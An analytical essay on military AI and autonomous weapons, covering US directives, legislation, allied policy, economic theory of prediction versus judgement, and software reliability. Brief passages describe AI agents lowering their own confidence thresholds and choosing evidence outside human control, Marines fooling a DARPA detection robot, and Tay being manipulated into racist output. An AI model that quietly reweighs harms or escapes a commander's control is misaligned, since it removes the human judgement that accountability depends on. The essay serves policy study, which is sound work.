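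A weapon that has passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. This could become awkward for software that engineers retrain every few weeks, because the directive sets no numerical threshold and somebody has to decide each time whether the change is substantial.

Many weapons never need the senior review:

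- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt as long as they have no autonomous mode. This covers most guided missiles, and drones such as the Switchblade.
- Supervised systems are exempt when they defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment.
- Supervised systems that defend drones or uncrewed vessels against equipment are also exempt, and here the text does not say that the attack has to be sudden or massed.
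- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too. A jammer is the obvious kind.

These exemptions cover only the senior review. The weapons still have to meet the standard on human judgement and pass testing and a legal review, and a commander needs approval before using a ship-defence system to hunt targets ashore. The directive doesn't apply to cyber tools, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons, such as Maven.

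The deputy defense secretary can waive the review, but not the human-judgement standard, in cases of "urgent military need". A legislative measure listed by AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly refused to discuss individual weapons, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The three reviewing officials may have rejected weapons, approved every one they saw, or seen hardly any. The directive is good evidence of what the Pentagon is willing to put in writing, but much weaker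 evidence that the review has kept any particular weapon out of service.

### The lawyers' review of a new weapon

Lawyers review all weapons, autonomous or not, separately from the senior reviewers. Article 36 of a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the 1977 treaty but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, Pentagon lawyers must complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

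The lawyers look at whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether its users can aim it at a specific military target. For a munition that chooses its own targets, unlike a rifle, the answers depend heavily on where it is used, because software that reliably recognises a tank in an empty desert may do badly in a town full of lorries. A review can deal with this by approving the weapon only for certain places and targets. The commander then has to respect those limits, so part of the legal judgement moves back to the person planning the attack.

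### What changed in 2026

The April 2026 revision of the targeting manual added a chapter on the future. According to NDTV, the chapter describes an expected move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the usual terms, humans would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. It isn't clear which actions are meant. They could range from moving a satellite to take a second look at the workshop to launching a missile at it.

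Other parts of the manual support human control, and the chapter on the future is not an order. The same edition adds material on reducing civilian harm and warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for the attacks in their area whatever tools they use. The manual also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply any. The revision does not seem to take the decision on the workshop away from the commander, but it does tell officers to expect that a machine might one day start the process and leave them to watch, even when the target won't move.

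A Pentagon official who was asked about the manual said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may be true, but mainly because the defensive weapons that do select targets, such as Phalanx, are old enough that people don't usually call them AI.

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, ordered annual reviews of the directive, and cancelled a Biden administration memorandum on AI and national security. The new memorandum's main purpose is speed. It never uses the phrase "human judgment" and mentions human oversight only to complain that competitors neglect it.

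The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A person who supervises the system as it runs and can intervene could satisfy that definition, but so could an analyst who reads the logs the next morning and changes the software. The requirement is therefore weaker than human control as usually understood.

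The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so nobody outside the government can say whether one exists. Officials may have missed the deadline, or they may have issued a new version quietly, as they did with the targeting manual. The January 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Critics worried about the deadline from the start. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how a revised directive would stop autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops. He also warned that enemies might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems, because an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. Horowitz, who has since left government, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons and that Congress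 is well placed to write the human role into law.

CSIS wants the new directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that commands other machines. This would make clear that the definition includes a program that sends out armed drones on its own, though the existing definition arguably covers such a program once someone connects it to the drones. The change would not cover Maven as American forces used it in Iran, because people chose the targets.

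### The Senate's version

The Senate's defence policy bill would come closer to covering tools like Maven. According to NOTUS, it would bar the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's standard for weapons to decision support, though the bill doesn't define the phrase either.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require people to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would make it much easier to settle arguments like the one over the Kargu-2 in Libya. Taken literally, the supervision rule could be a problem for a weapon like Harpy, which finds and attacks targets on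 its own. The bill would also put the senior review into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

The senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI technologies and largely accepted lethal autonomous weapons. They also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The testing requirement would have little effect if the office lacked the staff to run the tests.

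The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill in June by 18 votes to 9, but the full Senate has never debated it. A motion to take it up failed on 14 July. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Democrats blocked it in protest at the war with Iran, so the failure is weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions have. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. In mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It isn't known whether the language on human judgement will survive. Both bills expire if Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027.

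Even then, the language would probably return. The committee took most of it from a bill that Senator Jack Reed co-wrote, and the Democrats' victory in November puts him in line to chair the committee.

### Allied and Chinese rules

Britain's policy is worded differently from America's but has a similar result. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean a person supervising in real time, or people setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The captain who configures a ship's defences would meet the requirement under either interpretation. Britain has also said it does not intend to develop weapons without such involvement, a commitment America has not made. However, Britain is now debating whether to relax its position.

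NATO has no weapons directive of its own, because its members buy and review most of their own arms. In 2021 the allies adopted six principles for military AI, one of which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The Pentagon had used the same phrase in its AI principles a year earlier. The alliance's targeting cycle resembles the American one. In coalition operations, a government can give one of its officers a "red card", the right to refuse a target on its behalf, which adds a national decision to the commander's.

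Australia puts more emphasis on the whole sequence of decisions. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, it described a "system of control" that starts with design and legal review and continues through training, rules of engagement and the planning of each attack. People exercise judgement throughout this process, so it does not all have to happen at one stage. This fits how the targeting cycle works, but makes it harder to say which part of the system would have to be missing for a weapon to be unacceptable.

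China has not published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09, as far as outsiders know. Its best-known statement is a 2018 paper for the UN talks, which describes unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Such a weapon would have to be lethal and indiscriminate, act without human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, and learn by itself to exceed human expectations. Harpy would not qualify because it lacks several of these features.

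Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", but neither government has explained how this would work or who would check it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has answered the article's question of whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement or whether a commander would have to confirm each attack.

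## The view that AI makes human judgement more valuable

Armed forces might keep people in charge of attacks even if no law or directive required it, because they need human judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) make an economic argument for this view in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. Avi Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay is the former naval intelligence officer who described Claude's part in the Iran strikes. They expect armed forces to depend more on human judgement as AI improves, and they reached the same conclusion in a later journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

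### A decision in four parts

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. If a surveillance drone spots a truck that may be carrying a launcher 15 minutes from a town, the drone's video is the data. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, which includes recognising the shape under the truck's tarpaulin as a launcher and forecasting where the truck will go. Judgement means deciding how much destroying a launcher matters and how bad it would be to hit a farmer instead. Firing the missile is the action. Officers know much the same sequence as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

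Judgement here means only putting a value on each possible outcome, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it.

Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. How this affects the rest of a decision depends on whether the other parts are substitutes for prediction or complements to it. People use substitutes in place of each other, so cheaper margarine reduces demand for butter. They use complements together, so cheaper bread increases demand for butter.

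One technology can substitute for some human work and complement other work. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the example of the spreadsheet, which replaced recalculating figures by hand but made accountants and analysts far more productive. Image-recognition software similarly substitutes for the analyst who watches drone video and complements the officer who decides what to do about what it finds. If software flags 500 possible targets a day where analysts used to find 50, somebody has to decide ten times as often whether a strike is worthwhile. Good data also become more valuable, since easy predictions are useless if the data are bad.

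Goldfarb and Lindsay think earlier technologies also made human judgement more valuable in war. Industrial machinery took over much of the action by moving troops and firing from a distance, and digital sensors and networks later took over much of the data collection. Forces armed with guided weapons could be smaller, but their headquarters grew because people had to make sense of everything the sensors collected.

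In the economic model behind this argument, prediction and judgement are complements only when the judgement is neither too hard nor very easy. Agrawal and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a safe option of known value and a risky one whose value depends on the circumstances and takes time to work out. Better prediction usually makes judgement more worthwhile because it shows which circumstances to think about, so the person doesn't waste effort on cases that won't arise. But if the judgement is too hard, the person takes the safe option whatever the prediction. If it is very easy, the person would have thought through every case beforehand, and prediction then partly replaces good judgement.

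### Four kinds of military task

Whether a machine can take over a task depends, for Goldfarb and Lindsay, on how good the data are and how clear the judgement is. That gives four cases:

| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Logistics and administration: machines can do the work alone | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together |
| **Poor data** | Attacks on uncertain targets: automation is risky | Strategy and command: people do better |

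They expect full automation only where the data are plentiful and the goal is clear. An army has years of records on which tank parts wear out, and the goal of keeping tanks running is clear. Intelligence staff also have plenty of data, but the data are hard to interpret and may stop being relevant when the mission changes, so people have to guide the software and check its work. In strategic decisions, such as whether to widen a war, both the facts and the goals are in dispute.

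The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, because the machine will pursue the goal based on a bad prediction and may attack civilians or its own side.

Existing autonomous weapons fit these cases fairly well. A missile racing towards a warship is easy to pick out on radar and everyone aboard wants to stop it, so the Phalanx gun that shoots it down has more in common with the gearbox than with strategy. A mine applies a clear rule with almost no data, and mines have harmed many civilians, as one would expect from Goldfarb and Lindsay's table. Armies laid them in huge numbers anyway. The table is a guide to where automation works well, but an army that is losing may prefer a weapon that works badly to none.

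### What a better prediction leaves open

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate judgement with a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Besides the chance of fraud, the bank needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much it loses by paying a thief.

A strike decision has the same structure. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, p is the chance that the truck really carries a launcher, B is the value of destroying a launcher, and C is the cost of hitting an innocent truck. A strike is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

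p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives p > C / (B + C), where C / (B + C) is the confidence threshold. Suppose three officers all set B at 10 but disagree about C, and new software then raises p from 80 to 95 percent.

| Cost of a mistake (C) | Threshold | Decision at p = 80% | Decision at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | Strike | Strike |
| 90 | 90% | Hold fire | Strike |
| 490 | 98% | Hold fire | Hold fire |

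The software changes one officer's decision, but the three officers still disagree about how to weigh killing a family against destroying a launcher, or about how an ally would react to such a mistake. More video wouldn't help, because they already agree about the truck.

However, this disagreement matters less as p approaches certainty. At 99.9 percent, even an officer who put C at 9,000 would fire. Extremely good recognition would therefore make this particular judgement less important, which is the opposite of what Goldfarb and Lindsay expect.

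Their argument still holds because the formula leaves out harm to bystanders when the target is genuine. Suppose the truck carries a launcher but is parked beside a clinic, and an officer puts the harm to the people in the clinic at 12. Destroying the launcher is worth 10, so the strike does more harm than good even if the officer is certain about the truck. Many decisions in a town involve a similar trade-off.

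### Why war is harder to automate than business

In a 2023 article, Lindsay argues that commercial AI depends on institutions, by which he means the shared rules, contracts, courts and technical standards that make behaviour regular enough to predict. A bank, for example, handles millions of payments under the same laws and soon learns which ones were fraudulent. It can also count the customers who leave after it wrongly refuses their cards, so it can estimate what its errors cost.

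War lacks most of the conditions that AI needs to work well. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy lies. Lindsay also draws on theorists of war who hold that two governments with an accurate view of each other's strength and resolve would usually rather make a deal than suffer the losses of fighting. If so, most wars break out when at least one government has predicted badly. People on the same side also disagree about what they are fighting for and which targets are acceptable, so their instructions to a machine are unlikely to be clear or to stay the same for long.

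Lindsay tests this with a list of eight conditions that favour machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of examples, clear goals with clear feedback, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. War meets almost none of them well. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, as its supporters expect, the problem will change faster and the AI will work less well. War fairly easily meets only one condition, tolerance for error, because commanders accept that some bombs miss, though not in a hostage rescue.

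Part of the list is now dated. Lindsay considered AI poorly suited to command decisions partly because they require long reasoning and background knowledge, but language models now handle both much better than they did in 2023. The conditions about shifting goals and an adapting enemy are less dated because they come from war itself, not from the state of the software.

Lindsay's claim is also a matter of degree. Geography, doctrine and habit make parts of every war regular, and he expects automation to do best in the most bureaucratic parts, such as supply, recruitment and medicine. But crews in Ukraine have made huge numbers of similar drone attacks along a slow-moving front and filmed many of them, so part of combat now has the repetition he found in business. The software that has spread there mostly does narrow tasks with a clear goal, such as terminal guidance. That fits his reasoning,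 but the repetition also suggests that a long war can create the conditions for automating more of the fighting.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy to try to prevent this by using tactics that are new to the software, corrupting its data or presenting it with more controversial targets. In the earlier illustration, an enemy who can't hide the launcher can still park it beside the clinic. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI could make wars longer and less decisive. The long war with Iran is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence because it is only one war and its length has many other causes.

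### The Star Wars software

Lindsay's historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983 and critics nicknamed Star Wars. It aimed to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. The battle would be over within 30 to 90 minutes, so software would have to run most of it. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel that advised the programme on computing and published his reasons in 1985.

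He argued that programmers would have to assume how Soviet missiles and decoys would look and behave, and that the Soviet Union could change some of those features on the day of an attack. Nobody could test the system realistically before a nuclear war. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in use. The Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam the trucks that carried computers had debugging notes on their walls. A war lasting an hour would leave no time for repairs.

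Parnas did not think AI would help. He compared it to artificial flowers, which resemble real ones only from a distance, and he did not expect 20 more years of research to solve the problem. He was also troubled that people told him the software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research.

The rest of the panel disagreed. They thought the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central coordination and let parts of the system fight largely on their own, which would also make the software easier to test. The United States never built the system, so the disagreement was never settled. The cost, the immature weapons and the end of the Cold War would probably have stopped the project even with perfect software, so the failure to build it is weaker evidence for Lindsay's argument than it first appears.

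Parnas's point about repair has held up better. Israel's Iron Dome relies heavily on software and works, but it has faced thousands of rockets over many years, and its engineers can learn from one attack before the next. A shield against an all-out nuclear strike would have to work the first time. But the dispute was about whether the system would work at all, and Parnas wasn't proposing that people make the decisions in that hour instead.

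### More people, or people who decide?

Even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that AI raises the value of human judgement, it doesn't follow that a person has to approve each strike. Officers who write the rules of engagement might become more important, or engineers who choose the data and repair the software. The captain who sets up Phalanx uses a lot of judgement without approving any particular shot. Goldfarb and Lindsay leave open who makes the judgements and when. Lindsay finds the phrase "man in the loop" too simple because a real military system has many tangled loops.

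Some related arguments are only about how many soldiers fight. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns governments against using unmanned weapons to justify deep cuts in troops. Ukraine's need for drone operators supports that advice, but an army could follow it and still let its drones choose their own targets. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, argues that a country that fights with machines doesn't show how much it is willing to suffer, so its enemy may attack civilians to find out. That is a reason to put soldiers at risk, but it doesn't affect who should choose the targets.

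The theory does not require large numbers of people. When judgement becomes more valuable, an army may want better judgement rather than more of it. If Maven shrank targeting staffs in a war as much as it reportedly did in exercises, most of the jobs lost would be in prediction, and the few people who remained would each have more say over who is killed.

The theory can explain why people make the final decision only if they can't finish judging beforehand. Goldfarb and Lindsay believe this is true of complicated cases, which they compare to medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, so a computer could prescribe it. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient, so a doctor has to consider each one. An attack on a building in a city is more like treating diabetes, since the harm it does depends on who is inside that night. If most attacks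 were like that, the theory would explain human approval very well.

### Writing the judgement down

Much military judgement is already written down in no-strike lists, casualty limits and rules of engagement. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that automation is possible where people can specify their judgement precisely. One decision at the top could then govern thousands of attacks. A general could set C at 90 and let software attack every truck that scores above 90 percent. That would give the general enormous power and make a mistake about C very harmful. If many trucks scored exactly 95 percent, the software would attack all of them with C at 90 and none with C at 490.

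People are most useful in situations that are neither common nor very unusual, so Agrawal and colleagues doubt that machines will take the easy cases and people the hard ones. In common situations, people know the best response and can program it. In very unusual ones, nobody knows the best response, so the sensible course is a default such as holding fire, which a machine can apply as well as a person can. Holding fire when in doubt carries little risk on a quiet border, but in a battle it may get soldiers killed, which is a good reason to have a person check the decision.

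Decisions that now require human judgement can also become prediction tasks. Agrawal and colleagues note that when people make more decisions, engineers get more chances to study those decisions and program machines to copy them. A targeting system that records every approval and refusal is collecting examples of what its commanders consider acceptable. With enough examples, engineers could train a model to predict what a commander would decide.

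In a footnote to the original theory, Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can judge, explaining that AI had no way to work out human values beyond simple experiments. That assumption was reasonable in 2019 but is harder to defend now that a language model can read a commander's orders and give a plausible account of what the commander wants.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's supporters can still reply that past approvals reflect what commanders valued in past conditions. If peace talks begin on Tuesday, bombing a barracks on Wednesday could be a disaster, and nothing in last month's approvals would show it. Someone also has to decide whose approvals the machine should copy. This reply is strong for attacks with political consequences but much weaker for routine ones, such as strikes on tanks in an open field after hundreds of similar strikes.

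Commanders can also delegate without detailed rules. Under mission command, which grew out of Prussian practice and which NATO has adopted, a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend this to robots, with people commanding machines instead of controlling them. They regard human control as micro-management that suits only simple machines. But mission command depends on trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and when they assess whether machines can meet its principles, their answer for several is "Yes and No". Whoever carries out a commander's intent has to interpret it, which software could hardly do until recently.

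### What AI agents change

An AI agent is a program that breaks a goal into steps, uses other software to carry them out, remembers the results and continues until it reaches the goal. Agents are now usually built around a language model. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) that such agents would leave people with nothing meaningful to judge in parts of the targeting process.

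In one of her examples, a commander says in ordinary language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. With older software, programmers would have had to build in that goal in advance. An AI agent could search all the camera feeds, find a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes and identify the most likely truck. If the match was uncertain, it could send another drone for a closer look without human input.

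It is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and directing equipment, relies on one. But the Pentagon clearly wants them. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Soon afterwards the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct groups of unmanned vehicles in plain language.

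Agents would take over some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay assigned to people. In 2020 they expected armed forces to need more people to determine which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take. An agent that sends a second drone is choosing which data to collect. If it turns the order "protect the port" into a list of things to look for, it is choosing which predictions to make.

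The AI may also decide how sure to be before it reports a target, which amounts to choosing C, the harm from a mistake. With B at 10, acting on 80 percent confidence makes sense only if C is below 40, whereas at 95 percent C could be as high as 190. Davidovic describes an agent that accepts a lower score for a vehicle because it remembers that the shade of trees altered the colour of a similar one. That could be a sensible correction to p. It could also mean that the agent has given less weight to the harm of killing the wrong person, and an officer who sees only the result may not be able to tell which.

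Davidovic compares the officer who signs off on such a target to a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. She charges an innocent man. The prosecutor made the formal decision, but what the police officer chose to pass on explains it. Davidovic argues that, at a minimum, human judgement must be part of the explanation of why a target was hit, and she thinks approving an agent's selection does not meet that standard.

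She considers two other stages at which people might exercise judgement. Designers and testers do so before anyone uses the agent, but she thinks their intentions explain very little of what the agent does once it has revised its plan several times. Supervisors could watch it work, but it would process so much material so quickly that they would need another AI system to follow it. They would then be judging whether the software was running properly, not whether to attack.

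Davidovic's conclusion seems too strong for many attacks. Commanders have always worked from what other people chose to show them. The officer who approves the strike on the drone workshop doesn't go through the raw video, and most people would still say that the officer decides. She could reply that an analyst made the selection in that case, so a person's judgement still helps to explain the result. That is a good argument for keeping analysts, but the final approval is still a real decision, because an officer who knows about the clinic can refuse the strike whatever the agent has left out. Her argument is much stronger when the officer knows only what the agent has supplied about the place.

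Supporters of Goldfarb and Lindsay can also argue that an AI agent works towards a goal somebody gave it. An agent searching for a hostage, for example, did not decide that the hostage matters more than a ceasefire. In a 2024 paper, Lindsay describes deciding what is worth killing and dying for as the highest form of judgement in national security, and says that AI cannot exercise it.

This reply preserves the theory but weakens one of its predictions. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay expected judgement to spread downwards, so that even junior soldiers would have to weigh politics and local conditions while using AI. If agents do most of the interpreting at that level, judgement will instead be concentrated among the few people who set the goals. Presidents and generals would still be as necessary as they are now, but junior soldiers might be less so.

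Both sides of the public argument tend to overstate their case. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes Alex Wang, then the head of Scale AI, predicting that a force with AI agents "at the helm" would win before its opponents realised the war had begun. Scale AI has a contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to build planning software. Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, answers that war is a human enterprise shaped by judgement, culture and politics. That is true of the reasons for fighting, but it doesn't show that a person must consider each target.

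Software could also change how people judge. The defence analyst Peter Layton argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* that decision-support systems favour what staff can count. An officer whose screen displays p as 95 percent and has no box for C may think mainly about p. Layton suggests that this pushes armies towards attrition, where success means destroying more vehicles than the enemy can replace. He thinks it conceivable, though unprovable, that Ukraine's Delta software contributed to the static front of 2023. Minefields and artillery are simpler explanations. Still, his broader worry that software shapes judgement is a problem for the theory, in which people supply the values and machines supply only the predictions.

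Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic. Among other safeguards, she suggests writing some of an agent's limits in ordinary code that the language model cannot reinterpret. The confidence threshold is an obvious limit to set this way. A commander would set it at, say, 98 percent, and the agent could not lower it. The judgement about C would then stay with a person, although the agent would still choose much of the evidence that goes into p.

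## The view that machines are not yet reliable enough in combat

Under Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory, people would stay in charge even if software recognised every target perfectly. Many engineers have a more basic explanation, that machines still make too many mistakes in war. According to a Hoover Institution essay on military AI, a model learns from examples and becomes less accurate as situations differ from those examples, and war produces many unfamiliar situations. Forces can therefore trust the software only in narrow conditions, and the author concludes that this is why people still pilot Ukraine's drones.

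Cost may also be part of the reason. The small Nvidia computer that investigators found in self-targeting Russian drones sells for several hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Adding one could double the price of Ukraine's cheapest attack drones. But an army short of pilots would probably pay that for software it trusted.

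### Four ways to fail

The best-known fatal misidentifications by a weapon happened before modern AI. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the software's criteria for an anti-radar missile were so broad that a jet descending towards its base met them. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed an American Navy pilot. People were supervising the system but had little information from other sources.

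Software may also give no sign that anything is wrong when conditions differ from its training data. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force experiment with target-recognition software that had learned to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but reported about 90 percent confidence. An officer who took that score as the chance of hitting a real target would have greatly overestimated it.

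A weapon can also recognise its target and still fail to reach it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had sent it towards the station, where it reportedly picked its own target after being trained to recognise propane tanks. The Insider reports that it then failed to get round a building. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. A pilot might have avoided the building, but could easily have killed the same people by attacking the station.

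Enemies will also try to fool the software. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a robot that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built to detect people approaching. Engineers spent six days improving it while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed the Marines giggling under the box, but the engineers had trained the software only on people walking.

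The last problem is software that keeps learning after a force deploys it. Most military AI is static, so it doesn't change after engineers train it. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that combat changes a learning system after testers have certified it, and that an enemy can influence the change by controlling what the sensors see. There is no well-documented case of a weapon failing this way. The closest example is a civilian chatbot called Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016 and which learned from the people it talked to. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist remarks. For now this risk is a good reason not to field weapons that keep learning, but it explains little about why people control the static ones.

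### Rare targets and false alarms

Even very accurate software can produce mostly false targets if real ones are rare. Suppose it searches video of 100,000 vehicles, 100 of which carry missile launchers. If it flags 99 percent of the launchers and correctly ignores 99 percent of the other vehicles, it will flag 99 launchers and 999 vehicles that don't carry one.

The software finds 99 of the 100 launchers. But it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 vehicles, which is 999 lorries, vans and buses. Only 99 of the 1,098 vehicles on its list, or about 9 percent, carry a launcher.

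The general formula is

share of flags that are right = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of vehicles that carry launchers (the base rate), s is the chance that the software flags a launcher, and f is the chance that it flags something else. Here that gives 0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01), or 0.09. The same software does much better or worse as the base rate changes:

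| Launchers among 100,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The top row resembles an armoured column in a desert, and the bottom rows resemble a city. The table also shows that the software's flags become less reliable as a campaign succeeds. If an air force destroys 900 of the 1,000 launchers it has to find, the share of correct flags falls from half to 9 percent, even though the software has not changed. A unit that learned to trust the software in the first week could be hitting mostly lorries three weeks later.

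More accurate software would help, but even at 99.9 percent accuracy, half the flagged vehicles would be false alarms if there were 100 launchers. A second check would help more. If another system that is also 99 percent accurate checked the 1,098 flagged vehicles, it would keep 98 launchers and about 10 other vehicles, so 91 percent of the final list would be right. This works only if the two systems make different mistakes. A tarpaulin that causes an error with one camera will often cause the same error with another, so the best check uses a different kind of information, such as the fact that the lorry belongs to a bakery.

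During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many batteries, errors were likely to kill someone, even at a very low rate.

A soldier who was 99 percent accurate would make just as many mistakes with the same 100,000 vehicles, but no soldier could check them all. A patrol usually checks a vehicle because it already has some reason to suspect it, which raises the base rate. Software can search every vehicle, so it produces many more false alarms. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against letting software attack whatever it flags across a wide area, but a weak one against using it on a battlefield where nearly every vehicle is a tank.

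### Why testing doesn't settle it

Tests could in principle show when a weapon is reliable enough, but they would require many trials. A weapon that fails 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 live tests in a row, so 20 perfect tests show only that the failure rate is probably below about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 attacks would take roughly 3,000 perfect trials. Armies can rarely afford that many with real missiles and a realistic opponent. Simulations are cheap, but they test a weapon only against surprises that their programmers thought of.

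These figures are also a reliable guide to combat only if the war resembles the tests. The enemy has good reason to prevent this, and can change its camouflage after seeing what the weapon attacks.

Carol Kuntz argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* (2025), a study for CSIS, that the Pentagon lacks a general way to predict how accurate its AI will be in new conditions. Some programmes measure their own software very well, but Kuntz finds no sign of department-wide measures that commanders or White House officials could use to judge what to expect from an algorithm before they authorise its use. In its guidance, the Pentagon asks for AI to be "reliable" and "traceable" but does not provide the means to measure this. Kuntz traces errors to flawed training data, flawed algorithms and users who misread the result, for example by taking "99 percent accurate" to mean that 99 percent of the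 lorries flagged as carrying launchers actually carry them.

Kuntz, who does not oppose autonomous weapons, thinks the United States needs a network of sensors and weapons across a region that could find an invasion force heading for Taiwan, assign a missile to each target and launch, possibly without a person approving each shot. Nothing on that scale appears to exist. Iron Dome does something similar over a small area and reportedly stops 90 percent of the missiles it engages, but enough rockets at once would overwhelm it. She wants selected military commands and the Pentagon's AI office to compete for a few years to build better prediction tools, after which the defense secretary would choose the best.

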